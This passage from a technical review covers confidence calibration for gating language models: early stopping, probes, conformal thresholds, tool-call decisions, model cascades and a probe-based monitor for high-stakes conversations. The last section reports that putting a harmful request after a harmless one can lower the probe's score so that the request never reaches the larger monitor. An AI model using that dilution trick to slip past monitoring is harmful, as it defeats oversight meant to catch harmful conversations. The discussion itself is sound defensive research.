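Written reasoning also breaks calibration, because the model cannot predict which answer its reasoning will reach. Pretrained models that reasoned about mathematics were underconfident. If 30 of 50 reasoning chains end in the same number, the confidence in that number is 0.60, but on school mathematics the most common answer was almost always right.

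Models with both post-training and written reasoning were underconfident on school mathematics and overconfident on competition problems. A correction fitted on the school problems would raise the models' confidence and so worsen their overconfidence on the competition problems. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning models are overconfident mainly when they are wrong, and more so as the reasoning gets longer. The paper therefore has the model judge whether its reasoning is sufficient before stopping.

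This is good evidence for the first view's claim that one should not read raw confidence as a probability. It does not directly test Yang and colleagues' gate, because sampling 50 chains would take far more compute than any gate could save, and the share of chains that agree is a different score from the token probabilities in one trial answer.

### Probes that check intermediate answers

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use answers that the model has already written in its reasoning, instead of asking for a trial answer. They split the reasoning at words such as "wait" and "alternatively" and merge the pieces until each contains an answer. Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, labels these answers as right or wrong. A probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states, learns to predict the label from the last layer's state at the end of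 each piece. It therefore classifies at intermediate points in the text, not at intermediate layers of the network. In many cases a linear probe was enough.

On new problems from the dataset used for training, the probes had an ECE between 0.01 and 0.14 across six models and four datasets. The next table shows the results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters when the problems came from a different dataset. GSM8K contains school word problems, MATH contains competition problems, and KnowLogic contains logic puzzles. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by the ECE.

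| Probe trained on | Tested on GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.08 | 0.69, 0.25 | 0.56, 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83, 0.04 | 0.84, 0.03 | 0.76, 0.28 | 0.63, 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77, 0.17 | 0.74, 0.19 | 0.81, 0.31 | 0.67, 0.07 |

On AIME, a probe trained on AIME itself had an AUROC of 0.80 and an ECE of 0.10. The KnowLogic probe ranked AIME answers just as well, but its ECE was three times as high. An operator could still use it after choosing a new threshold. The GSM8K probe had the opposite problem on KnowLogic. It barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.56, although its ECE was only 0.10. The AIME results come from only 30 problems, so small differences between them mean little.

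Zhang and colleagues tested early stopping with the same Llama model on MATH, the dataset where its probe was best calibrated. With full reasoning, the model answered 88.6% of problems correctly. Stopping at a confidence threshold of 0.90 reduced the number of tokens by 19% with no loss of accuracy. A threshold of 0.85 reduced tokens by about 24% and accuracy to 88.2%, a difference of two problems in 500. At 0.80, accuracy was 87.4%, compared with about 82.5% for a rule that used a similar number of tokens but always stopped after a fixed number of answers.

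They justify these thresholds by the probe's good calibration, which would support the first view. But they did not compare the probe with a badly calibrated one that ranks answers equally well, and the transfer results suggest that such a probe could also work with a different threshold.

The hidden state also contains some information about an answer before the model writes it. On MATH, the probe's accuracy was 79% at the end of a piece and 14 points lower a tenth of the way through. About 77% of the answers were right, so a probe that approved every answer would have been about 77% accurate. The AUROC of 0.84 is better evidence that the probe could distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

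*Terminator* instead predicts where the model's *final* answer first appears in its reasoning. Stopping there gives the same answer as the full reasoning, even if that answer is wrong. The method shortened reasoning by an average of 14% to 55% on four datasets covering mathematics, science and programming, and outperformed earlier methods. This supports the second view, because the method is trained to predict when the model reaches its final answer, not whether that answer is correct.

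### A threshold for success and one for giving up

With either trial answers or probes, the model's confidence may never reach the threshold on a question it cannot answer, in which case it reasons until it runs out of tokens. *Conformal Thinking* therefore uses risk control to set two thresholds. The model stops and answers if its confidence rises above the upper threshold, and gives up if its confidence falls below the lower one.

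A constant lower threshold would catch only questions on which confidence is very low or falling. The method therefore raises the lower threshold as the reasoning gets longer, so that the model has to become more confident to be allowed to continue. After $\omega$ tokens out of a budget of $B$, the lower threshold is

$$\lambda_-(\omega) = l + \frac{u-l}{1+e^{-c(\omega - sB)}} ,$$

where $l$ and $u$ are its lowest and highest values, $c$ sets how steeply it rises and $s$ sets when. Take a budget of 10,000 tokens with $l=0$, $u=0.9$, $c=0.001$ and $s=0.5$. The threshold is 0.04 after 2,000 tokens, 0.45 after 5,000 and 0.86 after 8,000. A model with a confidence of 0.60 may continue at 5,000 tokens but has to give up by 8,000.

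Each threshold has its own loss. For the upper one, the loss on a question is 1 if the model stops confidently with a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. For the lower one, it is the share of the remaining steps at which the model would have had the right answer. If the model gives up with ten steps left and would have had the right answer at four of them, the loss is 0.4. The method chooses the upper threshold first and then the lower one, adding a margin for sampling error each time. If several scores meet the limit, it uses the one that wastes the least reasoning.

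In the main test, Qwen3-8B solved AIME problems from 1983 to 2025. The researchers chose thresholds on 50 problems and tested them on the rest, repeating this for 40 random splits. The loss on the test problems stayed below the limit with the margin, but exceeded it in many splits without the margin. The thresholds needed for the same loss differed widely between scores, which is the third view's main argument against choosing them by hand.

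The lower threshold helped most when many questions were too hard for the model. The researchers mixed AIME and science questions so that the model could not solve a quarter, half or three quarters of them. When a quarter were unsolvable, the upper threshold alone gave most of the savings. When half or more were, many runs with only the upper threshold used the whole budget, and adding the lower one saved tokens at similar accuracy. The lower threshold draws on the second view, since the gate has to detect when further work would be useless.

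Like the average limits for early-exit networks, the limit on confident errors is measured over all questions, so if only 20% stop at the upper threshold, a limit of 5% allows a quarter of those answers to be wrong. The guarantee also assumes that the losses change steadily with the thresholds and that the lower threshold does not increase the upper one's loss. When the researchers chose thresholds on questions with short reasoning and tested them on questions with long reasoning, the lower threshold did worse, but the upper one was hardly affected. In tests that switched between mathematics and science, the losses stayed within the limits. The theory does not guarantee this, so the margin must have been wide enough to allow for the change.

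*Conformal Thinking* acknowledges that a perfectly calibrated score would make risk control less necessary, because choosing a threshold would amount to choosing an error rate. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) applies risk control after the reasoning has ended. It uses the token probabilities of the finished answer to decide whether to submit it or defer, and limits the rate of wrong submissions. The method needs only one chain of reasoning per question.

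### Deciding whether to run a tool call

A language model that acts through software can do more damage than one that only answers questions, since a wrong command may delete someone's files. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) uses intermediate layers to assess such commands, known as tool calls, before the system runs them. The language model writes the whole call, and the logit lens then produces a draft of it from each earlier layer. A separate model measures how similar each draft is to the final call. A small classifier combines these similarities with the language model's confidence to estimate the chance that the call is correct.

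If a correct call is worth 1, a wrong one costs $r$ and doing nothing is worth 0, the system should run a call whenever

$$p - (1-p)\,r > 0, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{r}{1+r} .$$

The threshold is 0.9 if a mistake does nine times as much harm as a success does good, and 0.5 if the two are equal. The table shows results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on 750 test calls. The two value columns give the average value of the decisions per call, and the last one averages over thresholds from 0 to 1.

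| Source of the confidence | Smooth ECE | Value when mistakes cost 9 | Value over all thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | 0.184 | −0.323 | about 0 |
| The same, calibrated with bins | 0.041 | 0.000 | 0.110 |
| Intermediate layers, logistic regression | 0.037 | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Intermediate layers, random forest | 0.040 | 0.024 | 0.144 |

The first two rows strongly support calibration. The formula turns penalties into a threshold, and when mistakes were heavily penalized, the system with uncalibrated confidence would have done better never to run a call. The second and last rows have almost the same ECE, yet the random forest leads to better decisions. At a threshold of 0.9, using the calibrated confidence is no better than never running a call, while the random forest's score picks out some calls that are safe enough to run. This supports the second view's point that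 a low calibration error does not make a score informative.

The model's own confidence was still the most important input to the random forest, about three times as important as any other. The advantage of the intermediate layers also depended on having seen the tools in training. When Subramani and colleagues held out each of the 50 tools in turn and tested on it, performance fell to about the level of the calibrated confidence, which had used training data from all the tools. The data are synthetic, and a call counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly.

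### Passing questions to a larger model

A system can also defer an answer to a larger model. In the cascade of Hao and colleagues, described earlier, calibration helps to estimate how much better the larger model would do. For answers longer than one token, they take the average raw score $\bar z$ of the tokens written and fit two numbers, $a$ and $b$, on held-out questions:

$$c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\bar z+b)}} .$$

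If $a$ is positive, this keeps each model's answers in the same order, so the cascade groups questions by the small model's confidence as before. It changes only which groups seem worth sending to the larger model.

Calibration reduced the small model's ECE on MMLU test questions from 0.183 to 0.090, which is still far from perfect, but the cascade worked well. Averaged over all deferral rates, it recovered 70% of the accuracy gap between the two models on MMLU and 75% on school mathematics, compared with 50% for random deferral. Three calibration methods gave nearly the same results. Calibration therefore only has to be good enough to compare the two models, which is a weaker requirement than a trustworthy probability for each answer.

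The method also combined models of similar ability. On MMLU, a cascade of Qwen with 32 billion parameters and Llama with 70 billion was more accurate than either model alone. Changed inputs weakened the deferral decisions. The cascade remained clearly better than random deferral on an adversarial version of MMLU, but in a companion test on images, severe fog lowered the recovered share from 80% to 54%, hardly better than chance. Hao and colleagues name open-ended text as a limitation because correctness and confidence are both harder to define there.

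### Passing uncertain conversations to a monitor

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, use an intermediate classifier to monitor conversations rather than judge answers. Their probe reads the hidden states at layer 31 of 80 in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and estimates whether a conversation could lead to serious harm, as medical or investment advice might. Because the Llama model already computes these hidden states to write its reply, the probe needs about a million times less computation than a separate language model used as a monitor. Trained on synthetic conversations, the probe had an average AUROC above 0.91 on six other datasets.

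The probe alone is not accurate enough to act on. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues therefore pass the probe's uncertain cases to such a monitor and average the two scores. When a fine-tuned monitor with 8 billion parameters checked only the 40% of conversations on which the probe was least certain, the combination performed about as well as the monitor did alone on all of them. Adding the probe to the strongest monitor did not improve on that monitor's best result, but came close with much less computation.

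With a calibrated probe, the uncertain cases would be those with scores near 0.5. McKenzie and colleagues found the calibration too poor for this, so they deferred the conversations with scores closest to the median instead. This method uses only the order of the scores, like the budget method for image networks, so it supports the claim that a gate can work without calibration.

However, half of the conversations in each test set were high-stakes, so the median fell roughly at the boundary between the two groups. In ordinary use, perhaps one conversation in a thousand is high-stakes. The median conversation would be clearly harmless, and the doubtful ones would be near the top of the ranking. An operator would have to raise the cut-off to match, which requires either an estimate of how common high-stakes conversations are or a probe calibrated on real traffic.

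The cascade also cannot correct the probe's confident mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues found that placing a harmful request after a harmless one, such as one for help planning a trip to Barcelona, could lower the probe's score. If the score falls far enough below the median, the conversation never reaches the larger monitor. Training the probe on labelled conversations from the intended setting can reduce such errors, and as few as 32 conversations clearly improved its average AUROC.
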